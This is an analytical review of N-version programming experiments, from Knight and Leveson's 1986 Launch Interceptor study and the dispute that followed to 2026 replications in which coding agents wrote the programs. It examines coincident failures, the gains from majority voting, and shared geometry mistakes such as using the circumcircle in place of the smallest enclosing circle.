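No experiment measures all the programs that its participants wrote. Knight and Leveson's acceptance test used a different set of 200 random cases for each version, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. Suppose that several versions share a fault that shows on one input in 200. With separate sets, each version has a 37% chance of passing. With a common set, there is a 37% chance that they all pass and a 63% chance that they all fail and the coincidence is lost from the data. Some common faults were probably filtered out anyway, since every student had the same fifteen examples for debugging.

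Critics thought the 200 test cases were too few. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that they kept the number low to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. Nogueira and colleagues required programs to pass three basic tests, which were the same for every program on a given problem, and discarded the 40.8% that failed. They report that their main conclusions held under several other rules. Almeida and colleagues kept any program that passed at least one test, so their pools include programs that fail on most inputs. Knight and Leveson would almost certainly have rejected those programs.

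The choice of problems matters as much. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and excluded 824 as too difficult for language models, 342 as too easy, 255 because the human solutions were short, and six because they had more than one right answer. Models tend to get the remaining 224 partly right. These problems are useful for studying how failures differ, but they don't show how often models fail together on the programs people ordinarily request. When the researchers varied their thresholds, the number of selected problems changed smoothly, but that shows little about whether the correlations would change.

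Test inputs need the same scrutiny. Knight and Leveson say in their reply that they generated theirs to match what people at Boeing considered realistic use. They draw little from an earlier experiment in which versions failed on 27% of 100 inputs, because its designers may have picked difficult cases. Nogueira and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write the scripts that generate their inputs, and they left that model out of the comparison. But they tested GPT-4.1-mini, which is from the same company. If the two models tend to overlook the same cases, the test suite will miss some of GPT-4.1-mini's failures.

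Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson checked 241 results for each input, although only the last, the decision to launch, was a true output. Two versions could count as failing together because of errors in different intermediate results, even if both made the right decision. Mark Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no answer when it should, since otherwise a program that aborted on every run would count as reliable.

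The data often provide a check on the oracle. Six of Knight and Leveson's versions agreed with the gold program on all one million inputs. If the gold program gave a wrong output on any of those inputs, all six versions must have given the same wrong output.

Agreement between versions is less reassuring where the specification allows two readings. Ron and colleagues found that the missile specification leaves open which of two equivalent angles a program should compare with a limit. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function has limited precision, so borderline cases can come out differently. The oracle uses one angle, and some versions failed because they used the other. At least 27 versions agreed with the oracle on every input, so if the oracle had used the other angle, all 27 would have failed together on those borderline cases.

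Formatting can have an even larger effect. On 98 of the 99 inputs for Factors and Factorials, more than a fifth of the programs from commercial models failed, while human programmers had much less trouble. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models often did not produce the exact layout the oracle required. If so, programs with correct arithmetic and the same misplaced spaces would count as failing together on almost every input.

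## Coincident failures among human programmers

Knight and Leveson ran the first large experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Researchers in two earlier projects had assumed that they do, and had treated any output that two programs agreed on as correct, so they could not have noticed a mistake that both programs made.

### The Launch Interceptor problem

The specification came from an aerospace company and describes part of an imaginary defence against ballistic missiles. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and decides whether to unlock the launch button. It works in four steps:

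1. It tests the points against 15 geometric conditions. Condition 1 holds if any two consecutive points are more than a given distance apart, condition 2 if any three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius, and condition 4 if any three form a triangle larger than a given area. Conditions 8 to 15 apply similar tests to points that have others between them.
2. It combines the answers in pairs. A 15-by-15 table in the input states, for each pair of conditions, whether both must hold, whether one is enough, or whether the pair does not matter.
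3. It works out a final result for each condition. If the input marks a condition as irrelevant, the result is automatically true. Otherwise, every entry in that condition's row of the combined table must be true.
4. It permits a launch only if all 15 final results are true.

The experimenters checked 241 results on every input: the 225 entries in the combined table, a list of 15 results, and the launch decision. Because the later conditions repeat the geometry of the earlier ones, a programmer with one wrong idea about angles can get several conditions wrong. Knight and Leveson count each of these errors as a separate fault.

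Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine wrote the programs, all in Pascal. They could consult reference books but not each other. They emailed questions about the specification, and if a question revealed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. The specification had already been used in an experiment with three versions at the Research Triangle Institute, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove the ambiguities found there.

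Of the 26 students who returned a questionnaire, fourteen were working towards a bachelor's degree, eight towards a master's and four towards a doctorate. Most had only a few months of paid experience with computers. Their programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long. The students estimated their programs' reliability at between 0.75 and 1.0, and most of the programs were more reliable than estimated.

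Each version that passed its acceptance test then ran on the same million random inputs, each representing an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

### Ten times as many coincidences as expected

Six of the 27 versions never failed. The others failed between 2 and 9,656 times, so even the worst was correct on 99% of the inputs, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The z statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence.

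| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Failures shared by three or more versions are the hardest to explain by chance. If the versions had failed independently, each at its observed rate, three or more would have failed together on about one input in two million, but they did so on 704 inputs in one million.

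The worst version also makes the overall comparison look milder than it is. It caused half of all the failures, and by chance its failures should have coincided with another version's about 90 times. Removing it lowers the number of coincidences expected by chance from 127 to about 38 for the remaining 26 versions.

Some programs failed only on inputs where a program from the other university also failed. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on every one of them. A vote among these three would have been no better than version 7 alone. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, always together with version 20 from Irvine. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, although one might have expected students with the same teachers to make the same mistakes.

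Voting still reduced failures on average. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) averaged the results over all possible groups of three versions. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million and a majority of three on about 37, which is 19 times fewer. The same calculation for other arrangements, using the counts in the original paper, gives the following averages.

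| System | Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 700 | 700 |
| 1-out-of-2 system | 13 | 0.4 |
| Majority of three | 37 | 1.1 |
| Majority of five | 10 | 0.002 |

A buyer who expected independence would therefore have been wrong by a factor of more than 30 with three versions, and of several thousand with five. Inputs on which exactly two versions failed make up 44% of the coincidences but cause only 13% of the failures of the three-version systems. This is because two failing versions cause the vote to fail in only 25 of the 2,925 three-version systems that can be built from the 27 versions, while eight failing versions do so in 588.

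### The mistakes behind the coincidences

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Bishop reports eight groups of similar faults, with the most widespread fault appearing in four versions.

Comparing cosines instead of angles caused errors because the students' comparison function compared only the six most significant digits. The function can distinguish angles of 179.95 and 180 degrees, but it treats their cosines, −0.9999996 and −1, as equal. A program that compares cosines therefore goes wrong when points lie almost on a straight line and the limit in the input is close to the angle they form.

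Another mistake involved the angle formed by three points on a line. The angle is 180 degrees when the vertex is between the other two points and zero when it is at one end. More than one programmer tested for only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on a weak grasp of geometry and numerical analysis, and they say that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. However, Ron and colleagues later found an ambiguity in it over which of two equivalent angles to compare.

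Faults found in only one program were often simple mistakes. One student forgot to set a function's return value on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory, and the program failed 607 times. The number of faults in a program did not predict its reliability well. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while the version that failed most often had only three faults.

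There are at least two possible explanations for why so many of the faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others. Or the students may also have made many individual mistakes but caught most of them with the compiler and their own tests, leaving the misunderstandings that a programmer's own tests do not reveal. Knight and Leveson mention both possibilities without choosing between them. When Brilliant and colleagues later studied the faults in detail, they took the equivalent logical errors as a sign that some parts were harder. They thought that minor changes in the way the students worked would not have prevented many of the correlated failures.

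Two programs sometimes failed on the same input because of unrelated mistakes in quite different parts of their code. In a later reply to their critics, Knight and Leveson say this puzzled them until they stopped looking at the faulty statements and considered what each program computed along the path it followed for that input.

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes how he and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs on which some of these faults cause failures, by varying two coordinates and keeping everything else fixed. In the two cross-sections they show, the failing inputs form patches with no correct results inside. One patch showed up on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, but the other was so small that they needed a spacing of 0.000001. The radar points in the experiment were multiples of 0.1, so random testing could find a patch that small only if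 a point happened to fall on it. Ammann and Knight suggested shifting the points slightly, within the radar's margin of error, and running the same program again, which is cheaper than writing a second program. This works well for some of the faults, but others have failure regions too large to escape with a small shift.

### The dispute over the result

The experiment drew sharp criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and from three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA): John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson published a reply nearly five years after first presenting their results.

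Avizienis and Lyu offered their own experiment as a contrast. Six teams of two had written a flight-control program, each in a different programming language, and the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that Avizienis and Lyu should have compared coincident failures instead of identical faults, and they could find no sign that anyone at UCLA had tested whether the failures were independent. They also noted that identical faults were much more common among those that survived testing, since two of the five faults uncovered by later tests were identical. Five faults are weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones.

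The critics also objected to the choice of programmers. Avizienis wrote of "classroom programmers" and noted that his own had worked full-time for pay over a summer. Knight and Leveson answered that all of these experiments, including his, had used students, and that they could not see why a salary or two extra weeks would prevent similar errors. One of their Irvine participants had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, yet that participant's program failed together with one by a Virginia student who had no such experience. They suspected that professionals' programs might fail together even more often, because students' mistakes are more random. One experienced participant is not enough evidence to settle the question, and neither side had an experiment with professionals to cite.

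Critics also complained that the students had followed no proper method. Avizienis called theirs a "casual programming process", and Joseph argued that it did not count as N-version programming. Knight and Leveson said they had followed Avizienis's own published definition, which required only that people write the versions independently. They had not prescribed a method, but their students were learning software engineering and were free to use one. The resulting programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average.

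Critics also objected that the specification was only six pages long and that at least one student had needed just 327 lines of code to meet it. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages, and Avizienis and Lyu thought that a larger problem gave programmers more room to differ. Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA's specification left less room, because it laid down the algorithms and the intermediate values that the programs had to compute. The UCLA researchers had complained that parts of it were overspecified. Knight and Leveson had left out all advice on how to solve the problem, to give the students as much freedom as possible. Neither program was large by industrial standards, where even a medium-sized one has at least 50,000 lines.

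Kelly claimed that related faults occur in versions that have not been systematically tested. Knight and Leveson cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They found this unsurprising, because people who design tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

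Their replies are convincing on whether the failures in this experiment were independent. None of the criticisms accounts for the 704 inputs on which three or more versions failed. The critics had a stronger case in doubting how far the result generalizes, and the original paper had already conceded that point by limiting its conclusion to this one program. It also said that the experiment showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it fails to work. Bishop's later analysis of error masking adds a reason for caution, because the long chains of "and" and "or" in the specification can increase coincident failures by one or two orders of magnitude.

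The two sides were also arguing about aircraft safety. American regulators require that a catastrophic failure of a critical system be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of flight. Knight and Leveson did not think anyone had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this, and they thought it wrong to gather the evidence by flying passengers. Laboratory tests would take too long to provide it. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers testing ten copies at once would need on average more than 100,000 years to see a single failure.

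### Later experiments

NASA sponsored the next large test, in which sixty programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of a program that detects faulty motion sensors on an aircraft and computes the aircraft's acceleration from the remaining sensors. Eckhardt, Knight, Kelly and four colleagues published the results in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and one of his critics wrote the paper together, and according to Knight and Leveson it confirmed that the failures were not independent.

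The benefit of voting depended on the state of the sensors. The researchers ran each version on roughly 900,000 inputs, divided among six combinations of simulated sensor failures. The first three columns below come from Littlewood and colleagues, and the last gives the result of applying the independence formula to the average version.

| One version, failures per million | Majority of three | Improvement | Majority of three if independent |
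|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2 times | 0.004 |
| 73 | 17 | 4 times | 0.02 |
| 83 | 17 | 5 times | 0.02 |
| 472 | 140 | 3 times | 0.7 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 times | 122 |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times | 2,460 |

The vote failed about as often as independence would predict when the versions failed often, but hundreds or thousands of times more often than that when they were reliable. The last column assumes that all the versions are equally good. If some were much worse than others, independent failures would have caused fewer failed votes, so the figures for the two unreliable states may hide some correlation as well. Van der Meulen later reported the same pattern in his contest programs.

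Single figures for the whole experiment are therefore hard to interpret. Bishop reports that groups of three failed, on average, only four times less often than single versions, while the average rates in Knight and Leveson's reply, 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, imply a factor of 30. The two figures probably differ because they weight the sensor states differently. Depending on the state, between 60% and 80% of the possible groups of three never produced a wrong majority, but for a tenth of the groups, voting reduced failures by a fifth or less. Bishop attributes most of the coincident failures to nearly identical faults, the most common of which appeared in five of the twenty versions. He says that programmers had misunderstood either the specification or the problem.

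Misread specifications had also caused most of the faults left in the finished programs of the early European experiments. In one at Karlsruhe, three teams programmed a reactor shutdown system. The specification accounted for only 12 of their 104 faults, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program, and omissions or ambiguities in the requirements caused every fault that remained when the researchers compared the finished versions.

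Avizienis and Lyu responded with stricter rules for handling questions and corrections, which Lyu then applied in an experiment at the University of Iowa with the avionics company Rockwell. The coordinators received 11 questions per team, compared with 150 in the NASA study, and announced each correction to every team. Bishop reports that no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing. Seven of the twelve versions had no known faults after a first acceptance test, and eleven had none after a second. No fault appeared in more than two versions. After the first test, groups of three versions failed, on average, about 13 times less often than a single version, or 58 times less often if the voting system also corrected the versions' internal errors. After the second, only one version still had a known fault, which could not make a majority wrong.

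These results support the critics' view that a careful process reduces common faults, but much of the improvement came from the individual programs being better. Too few faulty versions remained to show whether faulty versions produced this way would fail independently. The experiment also used far more acceptance testing than the earlier studies, so we cannot say how much of the improvement was due to the new rules.

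### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Voting among several versions of a program can be worthwhile even if their failures are correlated. Hatton (1997), in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, argues that several versions of ordinary quality are more reliable than a single version developed with the same total effort. On the Launch Interceptor data, one program would have to be 19 times better than average to match an average group of three. Hatton believed that the best development methods of his day could not produce that much improvement, and that the advantage of voting would grow as reliability targets rose. He concluded that several versions pay for themselves in the long run where failures are expensive.

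Eight of the 27 students wrote programs that failed less often than the average group of three. Six of those programs never failed, one failed twice, and one failed four times. But nobody could have identified them beforehand. A program that fails on 300 of a million inputs has a 94% chance of passing a 200-case acceptance test, so the test cannot reliably distinguish it from a perfect program. A buyer who uses a vote among versions does not need to know which one is best.

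Hatton's case is weakest in its assumption that voting helps more as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the Launch Interceptor programs by removing the worst versions one at a time, as though a better process had prevented them. The first removal halved the average failure rate but hardly changed the failure rate under voting, because the worst version had mostly failed alone. The improvement from voting therefore dropped from a factor of 19 to 11. It fell to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after fifteen. Littlewood and colleagues take the overall trend as support for Hatton, but the evidence is thin for the most reliable programs, since the factor of 92 corresponds to only four inputs on which two of the remaining versions failed together.

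The NASA data show the opposite trend, with the smallest improvements in the states where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was meant to answer this question. Their preliminary modelling suggests that dependence between versions can grow or shrink as the programs improve, and they doubt that anyone can predict which will happen.

The comparison also leaves out the option, noted by Bishop, of spending the cost of the extra versions on testing and analysing one program. He calculates that if each version has a 90% chance of being fault-free, a group of three is less than a third as likely to lack a fault-free majority as a single version is to be faulty. At 50%, the two are equally likely. By this calculation, which leaves out the benefit of outvoting dissimilar faults, extra versions are most useful to people who can already write a good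 single version.

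## Coding agents given the 1986 specification

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but they still failed together more often than they would by chance. Nearly all of these coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry, which 18 of the 48 tested programs shared. Voting removed most of the other failures but few of those caused by this mistake.

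### Sixty-nine attempts

Ron and colleagues used five harnesses with two to six models each, which gave 23 pairings of harness and model. Each pairing wrote the Launch Interceptor program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. A version entered the main experiment if it passed all 200 cases of an acceptance test.

| Harness | Attempts | Passed the acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6 | 6 |
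| Claude Code | 15 | 13 |
| Codex | 15 | 11 |
| OpenCode | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 48 |

Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong output. Shape of Code notes that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program, although most people who use a coding agent would tell it about the crash. Of the 23 attempts in each language, 18 passed in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

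### One large group of identical failures

Each of the 48 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if the versions failed independently (z = 29.20).

The paper groups the versions into broad ranges by number of failures. The table below gives a failure count for each version, calculated for this report from the paper's published averages, percentiles and correlations.

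| Number of versions | Failures of each | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | |
| 16 | 419 | the same 419 inputs |
| 1 | 969 | those 419 inputs and 550 others |
| 1 | 10,469 | those 419 inputs and 10,050 others |
| 1 | 435 | 435 inputs on which no other version fails |
| 2 | 10 | the same 10 inputs |

These counts add up to 18,597 failures, which gives the published mean of 387.44 per version. They also reproduce the published percentiles, the expected number of coincidences in each language and the number of pairs at each level of correlation, so a different pattern is unlikely to fit all the published figures.

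The 429 coincident failures therefore fall into two groups. Eighteen versions fail together on 419 inputs, and one pair fails together on the other 10. The students' coincident failures were much more varied, with two to eight versions failing on the same input.

If we leave out the larger group's 419 inputs, only 10 coincident failures remain. Independence would predict about 10, mostly because the worst version fails so often, so the test would find no evidence of dependence. Without the worst version, the prediction falls to about 0.3, and the remaining pair would still stand out. The experiment's result therefore depends on two shared habits, one far more common than the other.

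### Changing the language or the harness

One week before the study came out, Jones (2026) wrote in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that using different models and programming languages would reduce the number of shared mistakes. Jones also suggested pairing Chinese models with American ones, because their makers train them on text from different cultures. The experiment does not support the idea about programming languages.

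| Language | Versions tested | Never failed | Fail on the common 419 inputs | Coincidences expected | Coincidences observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2.70 | 419 |
| Python | 18 | 11 | 5 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 9 | 8 | 4.91 | 419 |

The third and fourth columns again come from calculations on the published figures. All three languages have versions in the large group, and the differences in their shares are too small to mean much. On average, two versions in the same language fail together on 55 inputs in a million, and two in different languages on 58. Asking for one version in Python and one in Rust to get different mistakes would have gained nothing here. Jones, who also writes Shape of Code, took a different position there after reading the study, writing that mistakes tend to be independent of language.

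Using different harnesses appears to reduce shared failures slightly. Of the 221 pairs from the same harness, 34 (15%) fail on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 907 pairs from different harnesses (10%). The gap narrows to 20% versus 17% without the 11 Codex versions, which did not fail on any input and so could not share a failure.

All 11 Codex versions were among the 27 perfect ones, which is the best sign that the choice of agent matters. If the perfect versions had been scattered at random, the chance of this would be below one in a thousand. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because nobody predicted beforehand that Codex would do well and because related models are likely to succeed or fail together.

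### A circle that is too large

The agents made most of their errors on conditions 9 and 14 of the specification. Condition 9 is true if some set of three radar points, separated by given numbers of other points, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program therefore has to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

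The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. In an obtuse triangle, which has one angle above 90 degrees, the smallest enclosing circle is smaller than the circumcircle. Take the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), which form an angle of about 127 degrees at the third point:

1. The longest side runs from (0, 0) to (8, 0). A circle around its midpoint, (4, 0), with a radius of 4 passes through both ends. The third point is only 2 away from the centre, so it is inside. No smaller circle could contain two points that are 8 apart, so the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 4.
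2. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −3), which is 5 away from each of the three points. Its radius is 5.
3. If the input sets the limit at 4.5, the points fit, because 4 is less than 4.5. A program that uses the circumcircle compares 5 with 4.5 and concludes that they do not.

The error grows as the triangle becomes flatter. If we move the third point to (4, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle still has a radius of 4, but the circumcircle's radius is about 80.

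The paper includes a function from a Pascal version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Claude Code. The function first checks that no two points are further apart than twice the limit. In the example above, the longest side is 8 and twice the limit is 9, so the points pass this check. The function then calculates the radius of the circumcircle and wrongly reports that the points do not fit. For an obtuse triangle, the first check would have been enough by itself.

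Obtuse triangles are common, yet this mistake causes only about four failures in 10,000 inputs, because the limit has to lie between the two radii for a failure to occur. Even then, if any other set of points really does not fit inside the circle, condition 9 is true anyway and the mistake has no effect. This is the error masking that Bishop described in the students' programs. Condition 2 applies the same test to consecutive points, but the failures were concentrated in conditions 9 and 14. This may be because wide gaps between the points leave fewer sets to check in conditions 9 and 14, so another set is less likely to mask the mistake.

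The mistake can cause two errors in condition 14, which requires one set of points that does not fit inside a first circle and one set that does fit inside a second. A program that overestimates the size of the circle needed to contain a set can wrongly accept a set for the first part and wrongly reject one for the second.

### Two correct ways to measure an angle

Ron and colleagues traced a much smaller group of failures to the ambiguity over angles in conditions 3 and 10, which test whether three points bend away from a straight line by more than a given amount, ε. The specification requires the angle to be less than π − ε or greater than π + ε radians. Each vertex has two angles, one on each side, which add up to 2π. According to the glossary in Knight and Leveson's appendix, programmers may use either.

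That is correct in exact arithmetic, because if the smaller angle is below π − ε, the larger one must be above π + ε. But the supplied comparison function compares only the six most significant digits, so it can detect smaller differences between small numbers than between large ones.

Suppose that ε is 3 and the smaller angle is 0.141591. The limit π − ε is 0.141593 to six significant digits. The function distinguishes these numbers, so the condition holds in a program that uses the smaller angle. The larger angle is 6.141594 and the limit π + ε is 6.141593. Both are 6.14159 to six digits, so a program that uses the larger angle treats them as equal and the condition does not hold.

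The oracle uses the smaller angle. The versions that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote use the larger one, which the wording of the specification allows, but the experiment counted the resulting differences as failures. These versions are probably the pair that fails together on 10 inputs, because no other versions fail together outside the 419.

Ron and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the common faults can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. This is fair for the angles, but those account for about 10 of the 429 coincident failures. The circle condition is clearly worded. It is met if the points can be "contained within or on a circle", and nothing in it suggests that the circle must pass through them, so the agents that used the circumcircle got the geometry wrong.

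### The agents' mistakes and the students'

The students made very similar mistakes. Some forgot that three points on a line can also form an angle of zero, which Knight and Leveson describe as an incomplete case analysis. Using the circumcircle is the same sort of mistake, because it gives the right answer for one class of triangles and the programmer has overlooked the other.

The trouble over angles resembles a mistake in four of the student programs, which compared cosines. Both are harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong in six-digit arithmetic. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the cosine mistake, but its writers made a similar one in the glossary, where they assured programmers that either angle would do.

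The agents' remaining faults also mainly involved geometry and special cases. One version used a wrong formula for the radius of the circumcircle. Another misread condition 7 and measured a point's distance to the segment between two other points instead of to the line through them. The point (7, 3), for example, is 3 from the line through (0, 0) and (4, 0), but about 4.2 from the segment between them. Some versions left out the rule that conditions 8, 12 and 13 are false when there are fewer than three points.

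That last omission may explain the worst version's failures. An input can contain from 2 to 100 points. If the test generator picks each number equally often, about 10,100 inputs in a million will have exactly two points, close to the 10,050 on which only the worst version fails. A fault on two-point inputs would also explain why those failures never coincide with failures that need three points or more. If this is right, one test with two points would have exposed the fault.

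Ron and colleagues list no slips like the student's function that sometimes returned whatever was in memory, or the call that used the wrong point's height. Modern compilers and the agents' own test runs may catch such slips. A misunderstanding is harder to catch, because an agent that treats the circumcircle as correct will probably write tests that expect it.

The biggest difference is that the agents' most common fault appeared in 18 of 48 versions, or 38%, while the students' most common fault appeared in four of 27, or 15%. The students' failures also coincided for more varied reasons, including the dissimilar errors that Brilliant and colleagues found, whereas two shared mistakes seem to be enough to explain every coincident failure among the agents' versions.

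### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. They counted a group as failing on an input when at least two of its members failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful and call their results the strongest evidence for it so far.

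Both figures follow directly from the pattern of failures. There are 153 ways to choose two versions from the 18 that share the large set of failures, and each of these pairs can join any of the 30 other versions, which makes 4,590 groups. Another 816 groups consist entirely of versions from the 18. All of these 5,406 groups fail on the 419 inputs. A further 46 groups contain the pair that shares 10 failures. So

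17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 groups never fail, and

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99 failures per group on average.

Most of the threefold improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. The worst version produced 10,469 of the 18,597 failures. Without it, the mean is 173 failures for a single version and, by the same calculation, 123 for a group of three, an improvement of only 1.4 times. The table compares these figures with those that Littlewood and colleagues calculated for the students' programs.

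| Versions | One version, failures per million | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| 26 by students, without the worst | 354 | 32 | 11 times |
| 48 by agents | 387 | 131 | 3 times |
| 47 by agents, without the worst | 173 | 123 | 1.4 times |

The average agent's program was about twice as reliable as the average student's, but a vote among three agents' programs failed three to four times as often as a vote among three students' programs. If the agents' programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. The actual failure rate was over 400 times that. For the students, the actual rate was about 30 times what independent failures would have produced.

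Eckhardt and Lee's theory explains why. On each of the 419 common inputs, 37.5% of versions fail, and the majority is wrong in 31% of groups of three, which is hardly better. This rate falls slowly as the groups get larger. By the same arithmetic, a majority vote among five of the agents' versions would fail on an average of 111 inputs in a million, compared with 10 for the students' versions. Few people would want to run all 48 versions to get one answer, though a vote among them would have been right every time because no more than 18 ever fail together.

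Voting did protect against the worst outcome. Somebody who picked one version at random had a 1 in 48 chance of getting the program that fails on 1% of inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419 of the million inputs. Testing would have given the same protection with less effort, provided that the tester had an oracle. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 12% chance of passing a test with 200 random cases and almost no chance of passing one with 1,000. With 10,000 cases, a tester would also catch the circle mistake in 98% of the versions that contain it. Even that test is small compared with the million runs that Ron and colleagues gave each program.

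The result only weakly supports Hatton's argument that three ordinary versions are better than one good one. In this experiment, a single program that had passed a longer test would probably have been more reliable than the average group of three.

### A second look at the data

Shape of Code recalculated the coincidences and got somewhat different numbers from the paper's, but they lead to the same conclusion. For Pascal, Python and Rust, it gives 426, 424 and 424 coincident failures, where independence predicts 6, 57 and 6. The usual normal approximation works badly when failures are very rare, according to the post, which recommends an exact binomial test instead. For Pascal, the paper's p-value is about 10 to the power −13,935 and an exact calculation gives roughly 10 to the power −739, but both are so small that the difference doesn't matter.

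A week later, Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) described a rerun of the programs with data from Ron. In the published results it examined, 14 programs had 421 failures each. Jones ran two of these programs, one by Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rust and one by GPT-5.1-Codex in Pascal, on five new sets of a million random inputs.

| Set of inputs | Claude Haiku 4.5, Rust | GPT-5.1-Codex, Pascal |
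|---|---|---|
| Original | 421 | 421 |
| New set 1 | 432 | 431 |
| New set 2 | 374 | 372 |
| New set 3 | 404 | 402 |
| New set 4 | 424 | 424 |
| New set 5 | 452 | 451 |

The two programs evidently do not behave identically, although the original million inputs showed no difference. The difference is very small, one or two failures in about 400, and might come from how the programs round numbers. "Exactly the same inputs" therefore describes only that original sample. Their failures still overlap almost completely, which matters to anyone who planned to run the programs together.

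The rerun also shows that failure rates change very little with a new set of inputs. Another program, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote in Python, failed between 9,944 and 10,181 times on each of the six sets. More of the uncertainty comes from which programs the agents happen to write.

The two accounts conflict on whether Codex's programs failed. In the paper, no Codex version that passed the acceptance test failed in the main experiment, but two of the four programs that Jones reran came from Codex, and both failed. Shape of Code refers to 56 or 59 programs where the paper has 48, so its programs probably came from a different batch. If so, the perfect record of the 11 Codex versions may have been partly luck, and a buyer who chose Codex because of it could still have received a program with the circle mistake or a worse one.

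### How far the result reaches

These results all come from one specification, about half of which is plane geometry. The circumcircle formula is well known, close to the right answer, and wrong only in some cases. Other programs might have several formulas like this, or none if they involve less mathematics.

Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one version. If a model's Rust version has the circle mistake and its Python version does not, we can't tell whether the language made the difference or the model makes the mistake about half the time. Ten attempts per combination would have shown how often each model makes the mistake, which is the difficulty function a buyer would need. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the experiment at another time or with a different temperature setting would change the exact counts.

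The models' training text may also include this problem and other people's solutions to it, because Knight and Leveson printed the whole specification in the appendix to their paper decades ago. A model that had memorized a correct solution would look more reliable than it would on a new problem, and several models that had memorized the same faulty solution would fail together more often. A fresh specification of similar difficulty would avoid both biases.

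The agents' and students' failure rates may also not be directly comparable. Knight reports that the original radar points had coordinates between −40 and 40 and were not uniformly distributed. If the new test generator distributes its points differently, borderline cases such as three points almost in a line will occur more or less often, which would change the same program's failure rate. Such a difference matters less for the proportion of versions that share a mistake, although a mistake that no test input triggers would go unnoticed.

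Shape of Code remarks that later experiments with people also had much lower failure rates than Knight and Leveson's, and infers that Knight and Leveson's students were unusually prone to error. The later experiments used other specifications and more testing, so they can't show how professionals would have done on the 1986 specification. Nobody has published an experiment in which experienced programmers and coding agents write the Launch Interceptor program under the same rules. The current comparison is between students who spent about 48 hours each in the 1980s and agents that got a single attempt in 2026.

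## Coincident failures across many programming problems

Nogueira and colleagues gave language models 224 programming problems. Faulty programs usually failed the same tests, even when different models had written them. Majority voting produced less than half the gain it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Two hundred thousand programs

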